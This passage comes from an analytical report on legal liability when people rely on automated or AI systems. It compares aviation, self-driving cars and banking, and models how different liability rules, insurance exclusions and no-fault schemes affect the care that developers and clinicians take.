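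The participants also knew that the patient had suffered serious harm, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee. This probably raised the share who sided against the radiologist in every version. It may have raised it most when the AI had flagged the scan, because the flag then looks like a warning anyone should have heeded. Real jurors also know the outcome, so hindsight is as much a problem in malpractice trials. Researchers could measure its effect by describing the same scan and flag to another group without revealing whether there was a bleed, and asking whether the radiologist had done enough.

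## How aviation, driving and banking assess human reliance on automation

Air accident investigators, like jurors in a malpractice trial, know how badly things turned out, but their job is to prevent the next crash rather than decide who pays. In driving, a British law will excuse the person in the driving seat while an approved system drives the car. In banking, American supervisors expect specialists to test a credit model before loan officers rely on it.

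### Who answers for an airline accident

American regulations make the captain "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and other countries have similar rules. Using the autopilot doesn't change this. In an emergency, the captain may break the flight rules as far as necessary. A captain who flies carelessly can lose their licence.

The captain doesn't normally compensate passengers, though. On international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the airline liable for deaths and injuries without proof of fault, up to a limit of roughly $200,000 per passenger. Above that, the airline can avoid paying only by proving that it wasn't negligent or that someone else alone caused the harm. A passenger's family can therefore claim without knowing what went wrong in the cockpit, while a patient whose radiologist and software both missed a bleed has no comparable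 right.

Under international standards, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings about blame should be separate. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, examines every civil aviation accident in the country, determines its probable cause and recommends changes. Under American law, the parties to a lawsuit for damages can use the facts its investigators collected but not its conclusions.

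Those facts come largely from recorders. Large airliners must carry one recorder that stores at least 25 hours of flight data and another that stores cockpit sound. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976 for mistakes that don't end in an accident. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension. The regulator pays for the system but doesn't run it, which gives pilots a reason to trust it.

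### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. His instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time. The airport's electronic glide slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent largely by eye, and they began it too high. The crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so when the pilot selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, the aircraft started climbing instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

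None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that this also switched the autothrottle, which normally maintains the aircraft's speed, to a "hold" mode that left the thrust levers where they were. At 500 feet the speed was correct, but the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700. Asiana's procedures called for the crew to abandon the landing at that point. They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

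A court could have stopped at the pilots' failure to watch their speed. The NTSB did put the crew's errors in its statement of probable cause, but it also listed contributing factors that were not the crew's doing, and its recommendations covered all of them:

| | What the investigators found | One of the changes they recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | They mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, monitored speed poorly and gave up the landing too late. They were also tired. | Asiana should reinforce its procedures for changing autopilot settings and calling out the changes. |
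| Training | The pilot had too little training in visual approaches, and the instructor supervised him inadequately. | Asiana should have its pilots fly manually more often. |
| Design and manuals | The autothrottle and autopilot were complex, and neither Boeing's manuals nor Asiana's training explained them adequately. | Boeing should develop and evaluate a change to stop its wide-body aircraft from getting too slow. |

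The NTSB's acting chairman said that the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014). That is automation bias, but the investigators also asked why the crew had expected the autothrottle to prevent the accident. In most other modes, it would have activated and added power. American and European test pilots had both questioned this exception while assessing the Boeing 787, which has a similar system.

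Asiana agreed that the complexity of the systems had been a factor, but Boeing denied that they had contributed and pointed to the 777's safety record, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Both companies and the maker of the evacuation slides settled with 72 passengers in 2015. Code7700, a website for professional pilots, turned the crash report into a case study and added the criticism that the other two pilots were reluctant to speak up.

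### Aviation's safety record

From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. How much blame-free investigation contributed to this record is unknown, because engines, navigation and collision warnings also improved. But investigators' reports led to some of those improvements, and confidential settlements probably could not have done the same.

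The Boeing 737 MAX is the main evidence against treating aviation as a model. Boeing had added software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. After a crash in Indonesia in October 2018, the American regulator told pilots to use an existing emergency procedure and allowed the aircraft to keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, and the two accidents killed 346 people. The captains had final authority on both flights, but this did little to help them against software that could overpower them in minutes. The regulator's response to the first crash was similar to telling radiologists to be careful with a faulty detector while leaving it in use.

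### Self-driving cars under British law

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates systems that drive from systems that help a driver. The government must approve a self-driving feature before anyone can use it as such, and the approval must state how to switch the feature on and off and where it can operate. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

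Each approved car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer, which is responsible for how the car drives and is named on a public register (Shakespeare Martineau). The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car runs a red light while the approved feature is driving.

The protection covers how the car is driven, including its signals and lights, but not the user's condition or qualifications, so a drunk user can still commit an offence. If the car signals the user to take over and she doesn't, she loses the protection once the time allowed runs out. If she does take over and an offence follows from something the system did beforehand, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still protects her unless her own driving fell below that of a careful and competent driver. This rule allows for cases where a user who was reading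 a newspaper moments earlier takes over a situation that no driver could rescue.

All of this concerns criminal liability. Compensation is covered by an earlier Act, from 2018, which makes the car's insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The victim doesn't have to show that the software was defective, whereas an English patient claiming from the developer of a bleed detector would probably have to show that and more.

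Inspectors appointed under the 2024 Act will investigate incidents involving self-driving cars, but their role does not include establishing blame. They have no track record yet. The government has said it aims to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, and according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, much of the detail depends on later regulations.

### Driver assistance and Benavides v. Tesla

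A driver-assistance system can steer, brake and keep its distance from other cars, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible for the driving. A radiologist using AI is in a similar position, because the software does much of the work and is usually right, and a person has to catch its errors.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide the fault for a crash between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, and as he bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

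McGee admitted that he had looked away, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to check that they were paying attention. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

The jury blamed the driver twice as much as Tesla, so Tesla's share of the victims' $129 million loss was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). This brought the amount Tesla was ordered to pay to about $243 million, nearly twice the victims' entire loss.

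In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court in July to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The cut would reduce Tesla's bill to about $170 million. Business groups argued in a separate brief that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026)). The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

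One verdict under appeal is weak evidence of how other juries will decide, and two Californian juries had found in Tesla's favour in 2023. But the verdict does show that a jury can blame a user for inattention and a developer for making that inattention easy or likely, without excusing either. A radiologist's lawyer could make the same argument about a detector that presents a doubtful result as if it were certain.

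The accident might also have been avoided if Tesla had followed an earlier recommendation. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The NTSB cannot force companies to comply, and Tesla had not done so when McGee crashed two years later. In aviation, the regulator can turn a recommendation into a binding order and ground every aircraft that doesn't comply. An investigation without blame is much less useful if no regulator with that power acts on its findings.

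The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash, and that an expert hired by the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer. After a plane crash, investigators take charge of the flight recorders themselves, so they don't depend on the airline to provide the data.

The British Act addresses another part of the Autopilot problem by restricting how companies market driver assistance. A company could commit an offence by giving ordinary drivers the impression that an unapproved car can safely drive itself.

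### Banks: testing the model

A loan officer who receives a credit score has little chance of spotting a flaw in the model behind it, so American bank supervisors have focused on the model itself. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its main idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understand a model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed.

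The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the agencies' earlier guidance in April 2026, keeps the principle of effective challenge and describes three kinds of testing. Reviewers examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. Testing should normally come before the bank first uses the model. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor won't reveal the code.

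Suppose a model predicts that 5% of a group of 2,000 borrowers will default. The bank should expect about 100 defaults, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 120. If 140 borrowers default, the reviewers have good reason to adjust the model. They can also check the decisions of the loan officers who use it. If the officers approve 500 applicants against the model's recommendation, and these borrowers default less often than predicted, the officers are probably using relevant information that the model lacks. If the borrowers default as often as predicted or more, the officers' judgment adds little. Hospitals could similarly compare AI results, human decisions and later outcomes for scans.

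Independent review can still fail. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades in its London office. The bank had adopted a new model that cut its estimate of the risk by about half, partly because a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The bank had model reviewers, as SR 11-7 expected, but they approved the model after only limited testing against past results and did not challenge it effectively.

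The new guidance is also less strict than its predecessor. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

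The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which act on their own within limits. The agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of both, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which uses the government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". The framework suggests stricter controls where failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. A basic program that can send payments may therefore need closer supervision than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents.

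The supervisory framework of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) distinguishes a person who approves each output before the bank uses it from one who monitors the system and can step in. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the monitor should be able to intervene in practice, as well as having the authority to do so. This is a better test than whether a human was present. The framework creates no enforceable standards, but banks usually follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026).

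### Banks: naming the manager

The OCC suggests that banks may identify an executive accountable for each use of AI. In Britain, banks have had to do something similar for all their main activities since 2016. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a regulator approves each senior manager, and a written statement sets out that person's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

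The case most relevant to AI involved an ordinary computer system, a new platform to which TSB moved its customers in April 2018. The move went so badly that many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready and had not checked that assurance properly. A hospital executive who accepts a developer's accuracy figures without asking which scanners they came from would be making a similar mistake.

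Such fines are rare, so the regime's effect on behaviour is hard to measure. It can also be unclear which manager is responsible for AI. The regulators have rejected a dedicated AI role, and Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer at many firms. That officer may oversee the technology while someone else runs the lending business that relies on it.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has declined to write special rules for AI. Ropes & Gray reports that in January 2026 a parliamentary committee called this a "wait-and-see" approach and asked for practical guidance on accountability. According to Freshfields, a review for the FCA then warned that the Senior Managers Regime would come under pressure as AI moves from helping staff to acting for them. But A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the regime will stay as it is.

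The guidance came out on 19 October as a set of good and poor practices, with one part on governance and accountability (LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026)). The lawyer David Rundle complained that it did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). In November the FCA added that firms using AI agents, and their senior managers, keep all their existing obligations (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)). It is therefore clear who is responsible, but managers still have to guess which steps would count as reasonable.

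### The three fields compared

| | Aviation | Driving | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named responsible person** | The captain, for each flight | The company behind an approved self-driving system, or the driver if the system only assists | In Britain, a senior manager for each main activity |
| **Records kept** | Flight data and cockpit sound, which investigators control after a crash | Data from the car, which the manufacturer may hold | Lists of models, test results and monitoring reports |
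| **Investigation without blame** | Yes, for every accident | Planned in Britain for self-driving cars; some crashes in the US | No, because the supervisor who investigates can also punish |
| **Independent validation** | A regulator certifies the aircraft | The British government approves self-driving features; American carmakers certify their own cars | Specialists inside or outside the bank test its models |
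| **Protection for the user** | Limited protection for pilots who report their own mistakes | Immunity from driving offences in an approved self-driving car, but none with driver assistance | None specific to models, but a senior manager who took reasonable steps is safe |

### What would work in hospitals, courts and public agencies

Recorders are the easiest feature for other fields to copy. Hospital software can already log when a flag appeared and how long the radiologist looked at the images, and an agency can log what a caseworker saw before deciding. These records would have to cover far more than aviation's 25 hours, though, because a missed tumour, unlike a crash, may not come to light for years. A court can record the risk score a judge received and the reasons for the sentence, but not the judge's private deliberations.

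Investigation without blame is harder to transfer to medicine, partly because there are too many errors to investigate individually. The NTSB can examine every aviation accident because there are relatively few. In the earlier calculation, a radiologist working without AI missed 100 bleeds in 10,000 scans, and no national body could investigate every such miss. Many misses also look like the natural course of a disease, and a doctor can't confidentially report a mistake she doesn't know she made. Investigators would have to look for clusters, such as repeated misses on one type of scanner, and examine a sample of them.

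Since 2023, England has had a suitable body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety without assigning blame and protects what staff tell it. In 2025, however, the government accepted a recommendation to move it into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. Doctors may speak less freely to investigators who work for the same organisation as the inspectors. Any such scheme should follow the American rule for air crashes, which protects the investigators' conclusions but leaves the underlying facts available. Without those facts, patients would lack the evidence they need for a claim.

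Independent validation would help courts and public agencies most, because their tools often face no outside test. If Wisconsin had required such a test, someone would have had to check COMPAS on the state's own offenders before judges saw its scores. The Dutch national audit office has shown that an outside body can check government algorithms. In 2022 it examined nine used by public agencies and found that only three met all its basic requirements.

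Banks have an advantage over courts and hospitals because they learn within a few years whether most borrowers repaid. A court never learns whether a prisoner it kept in custody would have reoffended if released, and a hospital often has no later test to confirm that a scan was clear. An institution's size also matters. American supervisors generally leave banks with less than $30 billion in assets out of their guidance, reasoning that these banks typically have risk management suited to their size. A small hospital may have nobody who can test a model, so it would need to share reviewers with other hospitals or rely on a national body.

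Holding a named senior person responsible would work in a large hospital or agency, where executives already choose the software and set the workload. It would require a regulator that can punish those executives individually and a clearer definition of "reasonable steps" than the FCA's. It would not work for a judge's decision, because no manager may tell a judge what sentence to pass. But the head of a court service could answer for buying a risk tool without having it tested.

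Protection for the user depends most on conditions found only in driving. The British immunity works because the car is either driving itself or it isn't, the government has approved the feature for particular roads, and the car must give the person time to take over. There is no such boundary between a radiologist and software that flags scans on her screen, because both are doing the same job at once. A regulator could create one by approving a detector to clear certain scans on its own, such as those from modern scanners where it is very confident. The developer or hospital would then answer for those scans, and the radiologist would never see them. If she still had to sign each report without time to read the images, she would be like the Tesla driver, responsible for supervising a system that gives her little reason to pay attention.

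## How each liability rule changes the care that developers and users take

Making a radiologist liable for scans she has no time to read won't prevent many injuries, but making the developer pay for everything may leave her little reason to look at the scans. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) ranks such rules by economists' standard measure, total social cost, which is what people spend on precautions plus the expected cost of the accidents that still happen.

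In Shavell's model, the best liability rule minimizes the combined cost of care and expected accident losses, even if another rule would prevent more accidents. In one of his examples, moderate care costs 3 and leaves expected losses of 10, for a total of 13. High care reduces expected losses to 8 but costs 6, for a total of 14, so moderate care is better. The Hand formula uses similar reasoning for one person's precaution, but Shavell's model also covers accidents that two people could each help to prevent.

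Shavell's two people are an injurer and a victim, such as a driver and a cyclist. A patient can usually do nothing about a wrong AI result, so in the example below the second person is the user instead of the victim.

### When users can catch the errors

Suppose a wrong recommendation can lead to an injury that costs £1,000. For each patient, the developer can spend £25 on better testing and the user can spend £20 on a check.

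| Who takes care | Chance of injury | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| The developer only | 5% | £50 | £25 | £75 |
| The user only | 4% | £40 | £20 | £60 |
| Both | 1% | £10 | £45 | £55 |

Both should take care, but most liability rules don't give both of them a reason to.

If the developer is strictly liable with no defence, it takes care, because that lowers its costs from £100 to £75. The user pays nothing whatever happens, so she doesn't check, and the total cost is £75.

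If only the user is liable, and only for failing to check, she spends £20 on checking to avoid expected damages of £100. The developer never pays damages, so it takes no precautions. The total cost is £60, made up of the £20 check and £40 of remaining expected harm, which patients bear.

If the developer is strictly liable unless the user failed to check, in which case the user pays, the user checks. The developer would then pay £40 without care and £35 with it, so it takes care too. The total cost falls to £55, the lowest possible.

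Making each of them liable for carelessness would also produce £55, but the 1% of patients who are still injured would get nothing. A court would have to decide how much testing the developer should have done. Shavell adds that people who are liable only for negligence have no reason to take precautions that courts can't observe, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror. The same would apply to how carefully a radiologist looks at a scan.

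The EU's Product Liability Directive could have much the same effect as the £55 rule when the software is defective. The larger the share of the compensation the developer can recover from the hospital, the more reason the hospital has to make sure its radiologists check.

The £55 rule depends on evidence of whether the user checked. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when no evidence is available of how the person and the AI system interacted. But it argues that a gap in the evidence "is not neutral" if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. A developer that wants to use the defence should therefore have to prove that the user failed to check, because otherwise it could benefit from keeping poor records.

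### When users can't catch the errors

Now suppose the check barely works, so that the chance of injury is 9% with the check alone and 4.5% with both precautions. Developer care alone is then best, at £75.

| Who is liable | Total cost if the check works | Total cost if it barely works |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £100 | £100 |
| Only the user, for failing to check | £60 | £110 |
| The developer, with no defence | £75 | £75 |
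| The developer, unless the user failed to check | £55 | £90 |

Holding only the user liable was the best rule before, but it is now worse than having no liability at all. The user spends £20 on a check that prevents £5 of harm, which wastes £15.

A court that applied the Hand formula correctly would avoid this waste, since it wouldn't call someone careless for skipping a £20 check that saves £5. A fixed duty to check, perhaps in a statute or a vendor's manual, risks causing the waste because it applies however little the check achieves.

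On these figures, once the developer has taken care, a check is worth its cost only if it prevents at least 40% of the remaining injuries. The clinicians in the knee-scan experiment would meet that threshold, but the least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment would not. If better software reduced the chance of injury from 5% to 2%, even a perfect check would only break even.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that courts make no mistakes, that everyone can pay damages and that a user checks only when it saves her money. Many doctors would check anyway because they care about the patient.

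### Prices and automation bias

The example also leaves out the price of the software, which can give the developer a reason to take care even if only the user is liable. Suppose the user is liable for all the harm, whether or not she checks. If she checks, developer care reduces her expected damages from £40 to £10, so she would pay up to £30 more for the better tool. The care costs £25, so the developer provides it. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models this case, and in its model making the user fully liable is the best rule as long as she knows how accurate the software is.

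A user who is liable only for failing to check the AI's advice owes nothing for errors that remain after she checks it, so she has no financial reason to pay for greater accuracy.

Automation bias can also lead users to skip checks that are worth making. Suppose the careful developer's tool leads to injury in 5% of cases without a check and 1% with one, but the user believes the figures are 2% and 0.4%. She skips a £20 check because she expects it to save only £16, when it would save an average of £40.

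Obidzinski and Oytana find that moving some of the liability to the developer can help by changing how accurate the developer makes the tool. The direct effect is to make the user even less careful, because she pays less when things go wrong. But if buyers overestimate how much each improvement is worth, the developer spends too much on accuracy, and bearing some liability leads it to spend less. The user may then take more care because the tool is less reliable. If buyers underestimate improvements, the developer spends too little, and the effect of sharing liability could go either way.

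Obidzinski and Oytana accept that a legislature would struggle to set the right share, because that share depends on how users' beliefs change as the software improves. Their model also has only one developer, which has no reason to correct its customers' overconfidence. Requiring developers to publish miss rates seems a more direct remedy.

### Shields and safe harbours

The American Medical Association has proposed protecting physicians from liability when they use AI as intended. This would resemble the rule that makes the developer liable with no defence. It makes most sense for tools whose errors doctors can't catch. For other tools, it gives doctors less reason to check, and if the developer isn't liable either, the total cost in the example goes back to £100.

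The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would instead make developers immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, which describe the system and how it should behave, and tell professionals about its known limitations and failure modes. According to Congress Docket, the immunity doesn't cover recklessness, and it lapses if the developer fails to update these documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering an important new failure.

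The Office of Senator Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* justifies S. 2081 on the grounds that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that standards that vary by state discourage investment. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

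In the example, this immunity would raise the total from £55 to £60 if checks work and from £75 to £110 if they barely work. Disclosure could offset some of that increase by helping users to check. If it reduced the chance of injury with a check alone from 4% to 3.5%, the total would return to £55. But Congress could require the disclosure without granting the immunity. If legislators adopted both this bill and the AMA's shield, a patient might be able to claim only against the hospital.

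A safe harbour for documented checking would protect a user who can show that she checked. If the record proves a real check, this works like the £55 rule. But if she can qualify by completing a £5 form that prevents no injuries, she will complete the form and skip the check. The total will then be £80, which is worse than under an unconditional shield. An opinion she recorded before seeing the AI result would be harder to fake, as would her hospital's results on test scans that the software misread.

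Maine tried a similar idea in the 1990s, when it let doctors in four specialties, including radiology, use compliance with official guidelines as a defence to malpractice claims. Hardly any defendants used the defence, and the state found no measurable effect on claims or premiums.

### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays injured patients without a lawsuit over who was careless. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. It covers treatment injuries, including those from diagnosis and equipment failures, so some injuries from AI errors should qualify. In exchange, patients generally can't sue for compensation.

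A 2006 review by Bismark and Paterson put the administrative costs of New Zealand's scheme at about 10% of spending, compared with 50–60% for malpractice systems in other countries. Care in New Zealand doesn't seem unusually dangerous. A study of hospital records from 1998 found adverse events in 12.9% of admissions there, while similar studies in Britain and Australia, where patients can sue, found 10.8% and 16.6%. The studies used somewhat different methods, so this is only weak evidence that lawsuits make little difference to safety.

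Even New Zealand might not compensate every missed bleed. The patient must still show that the treatment, or the lack of it, caused the injury. In *Adlam v ACC* (2017), a case about a child injured at birth, the Court of Appeal held that a "failure" to treat means a departure from some standard. It rejected the claim because the care had been appropriate given what staff knew at the time. A patient's claim could fail for the same reason if the bleed was too faint for any competent radiologist to see.

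New Zealand's scheme also does little to reward care financially. Workers' levies and general taxation pay for treatment injuries, so a hospital doesn't pay more when it injures more patients, and a software developer pays nothing. If nothing else encouraged care, the total in the example would be £100. New Zealand relies on complaints and professional discipline, which can be used against a careless doctor but not easily against a foreign software company. A fund for AI injuries could charge each developer according to the harm its tools cause, which would give developers much the same incentive as strict liability, but its administrators would need to identify which tool contributed to each injury.

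### AI exclusions and insurance premiums

Insurance can weaken any of these incentives. If the developer is liable and the user checks, the developer's expected claims are £40 without care and £10 with it. But if an insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones and charges them all the same premium, a developer who spends £25 on care saves nothing. The insurer would have to reduce the premium for careful developers by more than £25 to make care worthwhile.

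So far, insurers have focused more on whether to cover AI at all. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, according to Fenwick. Jones Day (2026) notes that the exclusion is optional and that other policies, such as cyber insurance, may still cover some AI losses. A lawyer told Insurance Journal that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use three such exclusions (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

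The ISO forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition clearly covers a chatbot but may not cover a bleed detector, although an insurer could argue that flagging a bleed is a response.

General liability policies often exclude professional services, so doctors and lawyers depend more on professional liability cover. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading to those policies too. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote a very broad one that excludes claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the insured. Under that wording, a radiologist who missed a bleed without using AI, but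 used a chatbot to tidy her report, could face a dispute with her insurer.

Other insurance policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this omission could also lead to disputed claims. But John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, says that adding a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

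Losing insurance cover gives a wealthy developer more reason to be careful, since it must pay claims itself. It may not have that effect on a small developer. If the developer has only £400 to pay a £1,000 claim, spending £25 on care would reduce its expected payments by only £12, from £16 to £4. The patient would also be left at least £600 short. Compulsory insurance would protect the patient, but it would make the developer more careful only if the premium depended on how careful it was.

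There seems to be no published evidence that AI insurance premiums reward care. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. Kenneally has a commercial interest in saying so, because her company aims to give underwriters the evidence to price AI risk, but insurers can't reward care that they can't measure. American doctors' malpractice premiums also reward care only weakly, since they depend mostly on specialty and location, and much less on the individual doctor's record.

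Since 2018, the NHS has refunded part of what hospital trusts pay towards negligence cover if they certify that they have taken ten safety measures in maternity care. Several trusts later had to return the money because they hadn't met the standards they had certified. A discount for safe use of AI should therefore depend on results that the insurer can verify, such as how many planted errors the staff catch.

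### Penalties in contracts: *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*

A hospital that buys scan readings from an outside company can't easily see whether the company's staff still catch the software's errors. The company could back its oversight by promising to pay a multiple of the hospital's loss whenever that oversight fails. A company with no real oversight would find that promise too expensive.

The multiple usually has to be greater than one because the hospital can't prove every failure. If it can prove only half of them, then to break even it needs twice its loss for each one it proves. But English courts won't enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer models how large a multiple the courts would allow. The danger in this model is that the limit is too low, because no company could then prove that its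 oversight is real.

The model makes two main assumptions about courts. They enforce more than the actual loss only if they accept that maintaining human oversight is a legitimate interest. And they accept this only in cases where the expected penalty is large enough to distinguish real oversight from a pretence. What people expect courts to enforce therefore affects what courts will enforce:

next expected multiple = 1 + λ × F(m),

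where m is the multiple people now expect, λ is the most that courts will add to the actual loss, and F(m) is the share of cases in which m is large enough.

Bauer sets λ at 3 for England. If people expect courts to enforce twice the loss, that is enough in 46% of cases, so the next expected multiple is 1 + 3 × 0.46 = 2.38. The multiple keeps rising until it reaches 4. If they expect 1.5 times the loss, that is enough in only about 1% of cases, and the multiple falls to 1, which is ordinary compensation. The tipping point between these two outcomes is 1.77. In the United States, where Bauer sets λ at zero, the multiple is always 1.

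Insurance matters because a company's promise is worth no more than the company can pay. If AI exclusions reduce what companies can pay to 1.5 times the loss for three periods or more, the expected multiple falls below the tipping point and keeps falling to 1, even after insurers restore cover. Random changes could eventually reverse the fall, but in most of Bauer's calculations this takes a very long time.

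The weakest assumption concerns whether courts will recognise human oversight as a legitimate interest in this sense. Bauer knows of no decision that does so, and a single ruling against it would leave England in the same position as the United States. The English figure comes from litigation over a loan whose default interest rate was four times the standard rate, which has little to do with overseeing AI. The tipping point also depends on the assumption that courts enforce the full multiple of 4 whenever they recognise the interest, even if people expected less. If courts enforced only the expected multiple, there would be no tipping point.

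Companies can avoid the rule on penalties by drafting the payment as a price adjustment, so the most the rule could cost them is the expense of redrafting. A computer has checked part of the model's mathematics, but not whether its assumptions about judges are realistic. The model also treats the chance of proving a failure as fixed, although a company that would owe four times the loss has a strong reason to make failures hard to prove. The practical advice for a hospital is to ask the supplier to agree to pay if its oversight fails, and to check that the supplier could afford it.

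### Evidence on real behaviour

Doctors can also respond to liability by not using AI, a choice the worked example leaves out. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, model a doctor who may be liable for discrimination if she follows a tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. As liability rises, she first uses the tool less for those patients. At higher levels, the developer improves the tool's accuracy for them and she uses it more. Moderate liability could therefore leave the patients it is meant to protect with less access to useful software. The model excludes malpractice by design, and nobody has tested its prediction on real doctors.

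A 2008 study by Currie and MacLeod, cited by Luan and colleagues, found evidence in American birth records from 1989 to 2001 that liability rules affect medical care. Complications of labour and caesarean sections became less common when states made defendants pay more in proportion to their own fault, and more common when states capped damages for pain and suffering. Greater personal liability may therefore have made obstetricians more careful, but they weren't deciding whether to trust software that was usually right.

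Nobody seems to have compared how often professionals check AI advice, or how many of its errors they catch, under different liability rules. If some American states adopted the AMA's shield, researchers could compare hospital logs and the results of planted-error tests in those states with those in other states, before and after the change.

Developers' behaviour would be harder to study this way, because they usually sell the same software everywhere. Hungary put the EU's Product Liability Directive into national law before most other countries, but a company selling one bleed detector throughout Europe would have little reason to make only the Hungarian version safer. Researchers could instead check whether developers selling in Europe publish more detailed miss rates or correct known faults faster as the directive takes effect.
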